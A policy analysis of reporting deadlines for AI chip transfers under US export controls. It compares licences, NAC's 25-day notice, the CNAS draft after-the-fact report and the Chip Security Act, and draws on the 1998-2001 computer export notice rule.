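# Advance notice versus after-the-fact reporting of AI chip transfers

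## AI chip transfers and the moments at which a report can be due

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American firm Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted where the most powerful of these chips may go, mainly to keep them out of China. Once a chip is abroad, officials see little of what happens when its owner sells or moves it. One remedy is to require owners to report every such transfer. The report can be due before the chips move or some days or weeks afterwards. If it is due before, the rule may also require the owner to wait for the authority's answer.

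Officials who are told of a chip sale in advance may be able to stop it, but honest sellers then have to file first, and perhaps wait while the buyer's data centre stands empty. Reporting a month after the sale avoids that delay, but by the time officials learn of a sale they would have stopped, the chips may already be somewhere they cannot reach.

### From the designer to the second owner

An AI chip here means a processor built to train or run AI models and powerful enough to fall under US export controls, or a server containing such processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most of those controls, lists the chips in category 3A090 and computers containing them in category 4A090. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) still uses both categories.

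The text of 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) classifies chips partly by "total processing performance". This is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations that a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800 (2 × 300 × 8). A data-centre chip is in the upper tier of the category if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and its performance density (a separate measure) is at least 5.92.

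According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), Nvidia typically sells its chips to partner firms such as Supermicro, which build them into servers, usually with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. The server makers sell to AI laboratories and cloud companies, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. On a large order, the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate together. The cloud company may later resell its servers to a second owner whom neither Nvidia nor the server maker chose. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens late in the chain, after distributors have sold the servers.

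US law covers some transfers of chips after they are first exported. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. A re-export, as BIS defines it, is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, an American-made item stays under the rules however many times its owners resell it. BIS also claims authority over many goods that factories abroad make with American technology.

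Under these terms, a cloud company that moves servers between two of its own buildings in one country, for the same use, may not have made an in-country transfer, because neither the end user nor the end use has changed. A reporting rule meant to track chips needs a broader definition, in which a transfer is any change in a chip's owner, its physical location, or both. A relocation is a transfer in which the location changes but the owner does not.

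### Why governments want to know where chips go

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls, justified them by citing China's use of vast resources to modernise its military. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says a primary enforcement problem is that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be. Sellers have little reason to find out, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. As Grunewald and Fist point out, a firm that has done minimal checks is therefore better off not knowing more.

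The news site The Information reported that a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs, for $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the GPUs in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. The GPUs went to China some weeks later, so a report on the first sale would have correctly given their location as Malaysia.

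Nobody knows how many chips travel this way. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. If that range is right, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

Much of the argument about chip tracking relies on estimates like this one, which comes from a simulation that extrapolates from a few reported cases. Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In the more likely one, vendors in China sell chips that shell companies have bought abroad. The simulation assumes 38 to 150 such vendors (press reports had found about 70 advertising openly, and reporters verified 25 of them), each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the other route, one to ten cloud companies in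 South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40 to 99 percent of them. They gave a 75 percent chance to the vendor route alone, 20 percent to both routes together, and about 5 percent to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

Seventy vendors would reach 140,000 chips a year by selling about 167 a month each. But the average in the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected was only about 200 per vendor per *year*, the bottom of the range they assumed. At that rate, seventy vendors would move 14,000. They judged, reasonably, that the range should extend higher because some single deals involved 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. In 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their central figure rose elevenfold in under two years, largely because of press reports.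 The estimate makes large-scale smuggling plausible, but it is far too wide to show whether a new reporting rule has reduced it.

A register of owners and locations would put officials on firmer ground, because they could then draw chips from it at random and ask to see them. CNAS worked out how many they would need to inspect. Suppose that 1 million controlled chips are abroad and 10,000 have gone missing. Each random inspection then has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on a missing chip, and the number of inspections that gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one is

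ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) ≈ 229.

Maintaining that level of confidence for every six-month period would take about 460 inspections a year, which is not many. But this estimate assumes that the register is current. If an owner sold a chip last week and has three more weeks to report the sale, an inspector who visits the old owner won't find the chip and can't yet tell whether it was honestly sold or stolen.

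### Five possible deadlines

Under **prior approval**, the party applies for permission, and the transfer is unlawful until the authority grants it. Export licences work this way, and the application can be demanding. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what an exporter must certify before BIS will consider, case by case, a shipment to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for the same product, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive, that the buyer will screen its own remote users, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples before export. Officials apply a presumption of denial unless the application includes these certifications or a promise to supply them before export. If officials do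 not respond, the seller has no licence and cannot lawfully export the chips.

Under **notice with a waiting period**, the party files the details of the planned transfer, waits a fixed number of days and goes ahead if nobody objects. During the wait, officials can look into the buyer, ask questions and object. Depending on the rule, an objection may block the transfer or require the seller to apply for a licence. If officials have a backlog, transfers they had no time to review go ahead, whereas under prior approval a backlog delays good and bad sales alike.

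A seller who owes **notice without a wait** files the same details before the transfer but may ship as soon as the form is submitted. The rule gives officials no right to object, and their silence has no legal effect. They can act only through other powers they hold, such as detaining cargo or alerting the destination country's government, and only if they read the notice in time.

An **after-the-fact report** is due within a fixed time after the transfer. Because the transfer is already complete, a lack of response from the authority does not affect it. The report can include facts that an advance notice can only predict, such as when the servers arrived and the serial numbers of those delivered. Officials can compare it with other records, investigate, and impose penalties. They can also order a post-shipment check, which is a visit or other test to confirm that the goods are at the declared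 location. According to CNAS, about nine in ten of the roughly 1,000 end-use checks that BIS carried out in 2021 were post-shipment checks, and the rest were done before a licence was issued. The reporting rule that Grunewald and Fist have drafted for AI chips calls for an after-the-fact report.

A party files a **diversion report** only when it learns that chips may have been diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that the rules forbid. The report is not tied to a sale. It tells the authority which chips are involved and where the party last knew them to be, so that officials can trace them and investigate whoever had them. If officials do nothing, the chips stay missing. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require exporters to file such a report whenever a chip stops confirming that it is outside the countries of concern. Without an automatic signal like this, the duty is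 weak, because a firm can avoid having to report by taking care not to find out about diversion.

A government can require both reports and licences. Grunewald and Fist, for example, intend the report they propose to add to the licence requirements without changing them.

### One sale on a timeline

In a hypothetical sale, a cloud company in one country sells 128 used servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs in all, to a buyer in another country. At $50,000 per GPU, the price in the Malaysian order, they would sell for about $51 million, though used machines might well sell for less. US rules permit sales to both countries, and the seller is honest. The buyer is either a data-centre operator that will run the servers for years or a shell company that plans to send them on to China, and the two look the same on paper. Grunewald and Fist note that someone can set up a shell company online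 within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose one.

In this example, the parties sign on day 0, and under the contract ownership passes on day 30, when the servers leave the seller's building. The waiting period is ten days, and the time limit for the after-the-fact report is thirty days.

| Day | Event in the sale | Deadline that falls here |
|---|---|---|
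| 0 | The parties sign the contract | None, but the seller can now apply or file |
| 10 | The buyer pays | None |
| 20 | The servers are still running | Last day to file notice with a ten-day wait |
| 24 | Packing begins | None |
| 30 | The servers depart and ownership passes | Licence in hand (prior approval); last moment to file notice without a wait |
| 33 | The servers arrive | None |
| 45 | The buyer finishes installation | None |
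| 60 | The servers are in use, or gone | After-the-fact report |
| No fixed day | Someone learns that servers are missing | The clock for a diversion report starts |

The ten-day wait need not delay this sale. If the seller files at signing, the wait ends on the day the buyer pays, three weeks before the servers leave. If the seller files on day 20, the servers can still leave on time, but an objection on day 25 would come after the buyer has paid and when the servers are already out of their racks and earning nothing. The wait would delay a sale from stock by the full ten days, because the machines are already boxed and ready to ship.

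The after-the-fact report arrives 27 days after the servers do. If the buyer is a shell company that never installs the servers and ships them onward on day 40, they will have been gone for 20 days by the time the report arrives. The seller will still believe the report is accurate.

The due dates depend on which event the rule counts as the transfer. If the contract had made ownership pass on payment, a rule triggered by a change of owner would have required the ten-day notice on day 0 and the after-the-fact report on day 40, even though the servers would have been in the same places on the same days. Because the parties write the contract, they can shift a deadline that depends only on ownership more easily than one that depends on when the servers depart.

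The deadlines can be compared by how well they deter smuggling, how much chance they give officials to intervene, and how much they slow legitimate transfers. Deterrence depends on the odds of getting caught and on the penalty, and a late report may raise those odds as much as an early one. To intervene, officials need the facts, the legal power and enough time to act before the chips are out of reach. The delay to legitimate transfers is the number of days a rule adds to a sale like this one when the buyer is who it claims to be.

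## Deadlines in existing and proposed rules for AI chips

As of late 2026, no US rule requires the owners of AI chips to report every sale and relocation. Exporters must obtain a licence or file a notice before sending certain chips to certain places, but most chips require no further paperwork after that. For example, a cloud company that later resells its servers from one unrestricted country to another does not have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Several proposals would change that, though only some set a deadline for notifying officials of a transfer.

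### Licences and a possible wait for Congress

A licence requirement sets no deadline for applying, and the exporter's wait depends on how fast officials process the application.

A licence requirement can also take effect in the middle of a sale. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence, even in countries where those exports would otherwise not need one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the list on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In the example sale, if BIS listed the buyer on day 29, the seller would need a licence before shipping the servers, but a listing on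 day 31 would come after they had left.

The January 2026 rule made it easier to get a licence to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China, but exporters must still get the licence before shipping. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the change as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for the H200 and AMD's MI325X. A US laboratory must test samples before the shipment goes to China, so some of the chips must first be in the United States, where officials can reach them. The test can confirm which chip is being shipped but not who will use it.

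The first licences under this policy show that chips approved for transfer may not have shipped. Lau and colleagues cite records that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November 2026. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. An official who used the licences to track chip locations would have wrongly counted hundreds of thousands of chips as being in China, so even where prior approval applies, officials need a later record of what shipped.

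Two attempts to extend licensing to most of the world have failed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted chip exports to countries around the world, with an exception for small orders. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it, as a former congressman recounts in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion piece against new chip controls. In March 2026 the press reported a new draft of a global licensing rule, which the administration then withdrew. A rule that broad could have covered the example sale, which currently needs no permission from the US government.

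Congress may add its own wait for AI chip sales to adversaries. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would require notice to Congress of these sales and give lawmakers 30 days to review them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The bill would cover any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip than the H200.

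House Republicans took the rules for arms sales as their model. For a large arms sale, the administration notifies Congress, waits a fixed period and may then proceed unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. If chip sales worked the same way, a seller would face two deadlines in a row. It would still have no licence if BIS failed to act by the first, but once it had a licence, the sale could go ahead unless Congress blocked it by the second.

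Later versions of the bill ban some sales, but accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. If the final text keeps both the ban and the 30-day review, the review would matter mainly for chips advanced enough to need review but not to be banned, such as the H200.

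### The 25-day notice

A licence exception lets an exporter ship without a licence if it meets stated conditions. License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) is the closest thing in the AI chip rules to notice with a waiting period. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to notify BIS "at least twenty-five calendar days prior to exports or reexports".

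The exporter files the notice on the same online system and form as a licence application. The notice describes the parties and the goods, including the goods' quantity and value. It must also give the chip's total processing performance and performance density, and include a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip, in particular whether it was for data centres. BIS's *License exceptions*, a guidance page that still listed NAC in August 2026, adds that a notice may name only one final recipient and one end user, and that a distributor may not be a party. BIS sends back notices that name more. The limit requires the exporter to identify who will use the chips, which may be unclear in a sale through a distributor.

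Within the 25 days, BIS can tell the exporter that it needs a licence. If BIS has not contacted the exporter by then, its tracking system posts either a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in its customs filing, or a statement that the exporter cannot use the exception and must apply for a licence. The system posts this answer on the twenty-fifth day. An exporter that ships without an answer has no number to enter, so in this respect NAC resembles prior approval more than an ordinary notice.

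Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* reported in January 2024 that BIS could use its 25-day review to refuse the exception even for a chip that met every technical limit. The agency said it would "require a license application for any notifications that raise concerns", which might involve the type of chip, the quantity, the end user or the end use. Exporters had asked for a list of eligible chips, which would have made the process less burdensome, but BIS declined because its decision also depends on the buyer and the quantity. An approval covers only the exporter who filed, so a second company that wants to ship the same chip must file its own notice.

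Unlike a licence application, advance notice gives the exporter a date by which it will have an answer, though that date can slip. The 25 days start when the system registers the notice, so if an exporter submits it exactly 25 days before departure and registration takes a day, the period will end after the planned departure. The count also pauses during a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event or a system failure lasting several days. A 43-day shutdown, like the one that began in October 2025, would extend the wait to 68 days.

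The NAC exception covers few of the chips that smugglers want most. It excludes items designed or marketed for data centres that are fast enough for the upper tier of category 3A090. It covers the slower chips in the category and fast ones sold for other purposes, such as gaming. The notice requirement applies to exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to companies headquartered in those places, wherever they operate. An exporter cannot use NAC if another part of the rules requires a licence, for instance because the buyer is on the Entity List.

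The notice also gives BIS little information about when chips move or where they go next. One filing covers repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user until they reach the quantity and value stated in it, and the exporter may base those figures on estimated future sales. Officials therefore learn only the maximum a buyer might receive. BIS may spend 25 days examining that buyer, but a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, then lets the buyer resell the chips to another company in China without notice to BIS, unless another restriction applies.

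NAC would not apply to the example sale, which involves data-centre servers and two countries open to them. But a 25-day wait would leave less spare time in the same timeline than the ten-day wait. To ship on day 30, the seller would have to file by day 5. If it filed at signing, it would have its answer on day 25, 15 days after the buyer paid and a day after packing began.

American exporters also give something close to advance notice when they enter a shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System before the goods leave, but they do not have to wait for officials to review the entry. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS requires this filing for goods whose classification ends in ".z", a suffix that marks items under the advanced chip controls. The rule covers all destinations and includes shipments below $2,500, which are normally exempt. The filing records an export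 from the United States, so a resale between two foreign countries does not require one.

### The CNAS draft, and a Senate bill without a date

Grunewald and Fist have proposed filling this gap with an after-the-fact report, drafted as a new section 743.7 of the export regulations and modelled on an existing report for thermal imaging cameras. It would be required when more than 100 items in category 4A090 change owner or location over any three-month period, if a foreign place or company is involved.

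A location change is any movement from one physical address to another, even between two buildings of the same company, so the report would cover relocations that are not in-country transfers under BIS's definition. An ownership change includes gifts and sales between affiliated companies, but not loans or leases. A register of owners would therefore not show when Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which is one way they have used them. Commerce issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

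For each item, the report would include the serial number, the product name, the new owner, the operator of the new location, and whether the item is lost. In their summary, Grunewald and Fist say that anyone who initiates a transaction would report it, but the draft regulation puts the duty on the previous owner. That is probably the better choice, since it names one responsible party. However, the previous owner must then rely on the buyer to report where the chips went after the transfer.

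The deadline in the summary also differs from the one in the draft. It is "within a month" in the summary, but under the draft the report is due "no later than within the last day of the month following the month" of the transfer. An owner who moves servers on 31 January therefore has 28 days to report it, until 28 February, while a move on 1 July allows 61 days, until 31 August. In the example sale, the report could be due between day 58 and day 91, depending on the calendar date of day 30.

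Monthly deadlines are convenient because a company can report its transfers together. But a seller who controls the departure date can gain a month to report by delaying a shipment from the last day of one month to the first day of the next. A limit of 30 days from departure would remove that incentive and match the summary.

The seller must enter on the form the date on which the transaction "is expected to begin" and the date on which it is expected to be completed. Expected dates make sense in a notice filed before a transfer, but by the time this report is due, the servers in the example sale have been at the buyer's address for weeks, and the seller can look up the actual dates. A seller who follows the form's wording may enter the dates in its original plan, and officials will have waited a month or two for a forecast. The draft should require the dates on which the transfer began and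 ended.

The 100-item threshold also makes the deadline unclear when a seller ships in batches. Suppose the seller sends 64 of its servers in March and the other 64 in May. It passes 100 items only in May, after the 30 April deadline for reporting the March shipment. The draft does not explain whether the seller must file a late report on the first shipment or may include it with the second. If the seller waits until July to send the second batch, no three-month period contains more than 64 servers, and it does not have to report either shipment.

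Category 4A090 covers computers, so an eight-GPU server presumably counts as one item. In that case, an owner could move 100 servers every three months without a report. That is about 3,200 GPUs a year, worth $160 million at $50,000 each. The Malaysian order of 2,400 GPUs would fill 300 such servers, which an owner could move unreported in three instalments. Grunewald and Fist warn in the same paper that smugglers can combine many small orders into a large cluster once the servers are in China. A lower threshold, counted in GPUs, would better address that risk.

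The draft remains a proposal, although Grunewald and Fist think BIS could adopt it without new powers from Congress or a larger budget. They also suggest a second after-the-fact deadline, under which chip designers would ask buyers to verify their chips' location by software within a month of the shipping date. Unlike the report, which comes from the party who gave up the chips, this request would go to the party who holds them.

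Grunewald and Fist mention that Senator Mitt Romney raised an idea like their report at a hearing in April 2024. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which he and four colleagues introduced that December, does not contain it. The bill would have required sellers of controlled chips to follow know-your-customer standards with foreign buyers, including collecting the customer's name, information on who ultimately owns it, and the place where it would use the product. Sellers would also have had to report to a new office in the Commerce Department on how they followed the standards. The bill did not require a report on each sale. It set no deadline for the reports it did require, but it let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines later by regulation.

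One part of the bill came closer to advance notice. The standards had to cover "identifying and reporting on potential customers or transactions that could pose national security risks", so a seller might have reported a suspicious buyer before shipping. But the bill did not set a deadline for these reports or specify whether the seller had to hold the order in the meantime. Its provisions on AI models were more specific. A developer would have had to notify the office before releasing a powerful model, and the office would have had 90 days to complete any review. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

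### "Promptly"

A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) also sets no number of days for reporting diversion. It would require anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip to "promptly report" to BIS on obtaining "credible information" that the chip is somewhere other than the location in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to. The draft does not define "promptly".

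The bill would also require a chip security mechanism for exported chips, and the choice of mechanism may affect how soon a diversion is reported more than any definition of "promptly". The draft's examples range from periodic audits at the buyer's site to software that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with a trusted server. Suppose the shell company in the example sale sends the servers to China on day 40. A daily location check might reveal this on day 41, but with a yearly audit it could go undiscovered for most of a year. In both cases, a report made the morning after the discovery would be prompt.

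It is also unclear what counts as credible information. A server that stops responding to location checks may be in China, or it may have a broken network connection. The May 2025 bill, as Grunewald and Fist described it, tied the report to a missed location check, which would make the trigger clear. Under the July wording, the exporter must judge whether information is credible. A deadline that starts with a missed check, and allows a few days to rule out a fault, would be easier to enforce.

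In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version the House committee passed still lists "periodic" inspections among the possible mechanisms. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. The objection is sound, and it applies to any post-shipment check on a predictable schedule.

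The duty might not cover the example sale. It applies to a person with a licence or other authorisation, and two of its three triggers depend on comparing the chip's location or user with the one in an application. The cloud company needed no licence for its resale, so there is no application to compare against. But the July draft would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and require authorised exporters and re-exporters to supply the information. BIS could use that power to require a report on every transfer by those companies. The draft sets no deadline for such reports, so officials would have to choose between advance notice and after-the-fact reporting when they wrote the regulations.

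The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42 to 0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost about $12 million in appropriated money through 2031. Townhall quotes the semiconductor industry's trade association as calling the security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

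Since then, lawmakers have sought to pass the bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include both in their version. Both were in it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include both in the final text, according to Eastland's anonymous sources, who said the bills had changed little. Neither was law when Eastland's article appeared the next day, because both chambers still had to pass the package.

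Nvidia has begun to build part of such a system itself. Eastland reports that the company will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. If the software works, those customers will produce the regular signal that diversion reports depend on, whether or not the law specifies one.

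The table sets out the deadlines as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Deadline | If officials stay silent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence, including H200-class chips for China | Export to a destination or buyer that requires a licence | Licence in hand before export; for H200-class chips, a US laboratory test as well | The exporter may not ship | In force |
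| AI Diffusion Rule | Export to countries around the world | Licence before export, with an exception for small orders | No licence, so no shipment unless an exception applies | No longer enforced |
| Global licensing draft of March 2026 | Export worldwide | Licence before export | No licence, so no shipment | Withdrawn |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced | Sale to an adversary of chips at least as capable as the H20 | 30 days for Congress to review | On the arms-sale model, a licensed sale goes ahead | Cleared for the final defence bill, not yet law |
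| License Exception NAC | Export or re-export of eligible chips to China, Macau and other embargoed destinations, or to companies based there | At least 25 calendar days before export | The tracking system posts a yes or a no on day 25 | In force |
| Automated Export System filing | Export from the United States | Before the goods leave | The exporter may ship | In force |
| CNAS draft section 743.7 | More than 100 items in 4A090 change owner or location in three months | End of the month after the transfer | No effect, as the transfer is complete | Proposal |
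| S. 5616 (the Romney bill) | Sellers' duty to follow know-your-customer standards | None set | No effect on a sale | Expired in January 2025 |
| Chip Security Act, July 2025 draft | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | "Promptly" | The chips stay missing | Later version cleared for the final defence bill, not yet law |

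## Notice with a waiting period: the US computer export rule of 1998 to 2001

From February 1998 to March 2001, American companies had to notify the government of certain computer sales and wait ten days before shipping. The rule was a forerunner of License Exception NAC. It is the closest precedent for advance notice of AI chip transfers because it covered computers and replaced a system in which exporters judged their buyers themselves.

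### Exporters as judges of their own sales

In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed its export controls on powerful computers and sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 1 was mainly Western Europe and Japan, and Tier 4 included Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The regulations rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a calculated measure of raw speed that might not match how fast it ran a given program. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored about 408 MTOPS.

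An exporter could ship a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS, equal on this measure to about 17 of those PCs, to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 without a licence. If the buyer was connected with the military or with weapons of mass destruction, the exporter needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. For computers between those two figures, the exporter had to decide which kind of buyer it was dealing with, and therefore whether it needed a licence.

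*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, states that the government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. It also reports that some officials and people in the industry concluded that companies could not tell military from civilian buyers in certain countries, above all China, because only the government had the necessary information.

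Exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a military user in China also received American equipment without a licence. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. Congress had already given the government a chance to review every sale of computers rated from 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, in sections 1211 to 1213 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997.

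### Ten days on a running clock

The exporter filled in the ordinary licence application form and ticked a box marked "Other" to show that it was a notice. Under the Commerce Department's rule in the Federal Register (1998), the ten-day waiting period began when the department registered the notice, which it did only once the form was complete. Commerce then had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Those agencies had nine days to object.

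A single written objection turned the notice into a licence application, and the exporter could not ship without a licence. If nobody objected in time, then under the act as codified in the U.S. Code, "the export or reexport is authorized". The exporter called an automated phone line to confirm this and could ship on the eleventh day after registration. An exporter who knew that the buyer was military or a weapons programme had to apply for a licence from the start, and clearance did not remove that requirement.

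Officials could pause the deadline on an ordinary licence application while they asked for more information or checked the buyer, but they could not pause the ten-day period for a notice. Ten days left little time to arrange a visit abroad, so the agencies must have relied mostly on what they already knew. An agency with doubts could gain time only by objecting. At the Defense Department, the act allowed only an official at assistant secretary level to object, which probably discouraged casual objections.

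The rule covered re-exports as well as exports from the United States. If it had applied to the example sale, the seller would have had to register the notice by day 19 to ship on day 30.

Exporters also had to send Commerce a report within 30 days of export, giving the export date, the buyer's address and contact person, the carrier, the waybill number, and the model or serial numbers of the machines. In Section 1213, Congress required Commerce to check, after shipment, every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a Tier 3 country, whether or not the exporter had needed a licence. The same sales went through a review before shipment and a check afterwards, and GAO audited both.

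### What became of 938 notices

GAO's audit, *Export Controls* (September 1999), reports that exporters filed 938 notices between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales (88.3 percent) go ahead without a licence and objected to 101 (10.8 percent). Commerce sent back the other 9 notices (1 percent) as incomplete. The objections led to 101 licence applications, of which Commerce approved 16 (15.8 percent), denied 6 (5.9 percent) and returned 79 (78.2 percent) without action.

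| Buyer's country | Notices | Objections | Share objected to | Approved | Denied | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 11.7% | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 10.5% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 3.2% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 53.8% | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| All others | 207 | 8 | 3.9% | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 938 | 101 | 10.8% | 16 | 6 | 79 |

Commerce returned some applications without refusing them, but the exporter still could not ship, because any sale that had drawn an objection needed a licence. Some applications were returned because the exporter had not supplied further details, usually about the buyer or its remote users, within 30 days. Commerce returned others at the exporter's request, because the customer had cancelled the order or wanted a different machine. Some exporters withdrew their applications and sold the customer a computer below 2,000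 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

GAO did not count the returns by cause. Commerce kept no record of which exporters applied again, though one licensing officer recalled that very few did. The review therefore stopped at least the 6 sales that Commerce denied and at most 85, or 0.6 to 9.1 percent of all notified sales.

The true figure is probably well below 85. Over nearly the same period, Commerce returned 84 (57.5 percent) of the 146 applications that exporters sent to it directly, without prior notice. At that rate, it would have returned about 58 of the 101 anyway. The comparison is rough because direct applications involved faster computers or buyers the exporter already knew to be sensitive, but it shows that Commerce often returned licence applications in those years.

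Commerce argued that agencies usually objected because they lacked information about the buyer. In a second report, *Export Controls* (November 1999), GAO replied that most objections rested on suspected military or weapons links, and that Commerce had later approved only 16 of the sales. The low number of approvals is weak evidence against Commerce's argument. If an application lapses because the exporter never sent the missing details, nobody learns whether those details would have cleared the buyer.

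Commerce received the notices, but most of the objections came from other agencies. ACDA objected to 59 sales, Defense to 55, State to 14, Commerce to 3 and Energy to none. These figures add up to more than the 101 sales that drew objections because two agencies could object to the same sale. They also understate the agencies' doubts, because an agency often kept quiet once another had objected. If Commerce had reviewed the notices alone, it might have cleared most of the sales that other agencies questioned. Of ACDA's objections, 29 concerned Chinese telecommunications buyers, which its officials said had close ties to the military. Advance notices for AI chips would probably need to reach other agencies just as quickly to justify a waiting period.

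India accounts for a fifth of the objections, mainly because the United States imposed sanctions after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In those cases, advance notice let officials apply the new policy to sales already under way, which a report filed a month after shipment would not have allowed.

Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and had urged Congress to pass the rule, named some of the blocked buyers at a hearing in October 1999. In testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), he said the review had stopped a $250,000 sale to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India and a $348,000 sale to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he described as part of China's missile programme. He said it had also stopped a sale to India's Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, which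 was already on British and American lists of organisations linked to weapons programmes.

These were established institutions that an official could look up within ten days. The shell company in the example sale might be a few weeks old and have no agency records, so it could easily pass the same review.

Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had received powerful computers without a licence before the rule took effect. Four of these buyers were in China, four in India and one in Israel. Commerce approved one of the new sales and returned the other eight applications. It pointed out that the nine equalled only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO took them as proof that the process could identify suspect buyers.

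GAO's interpretation is strongest for the five buyers in China and Israel, where the agencies objected because of the buyers' possible military or weapons links. The agencies objected to sales to the four buyers in India because of the sanctions, so the earlier sales to them may have looked acceptable at the time. In all nine cases, the review came too late to stop the sale of the computers the buyer already had.

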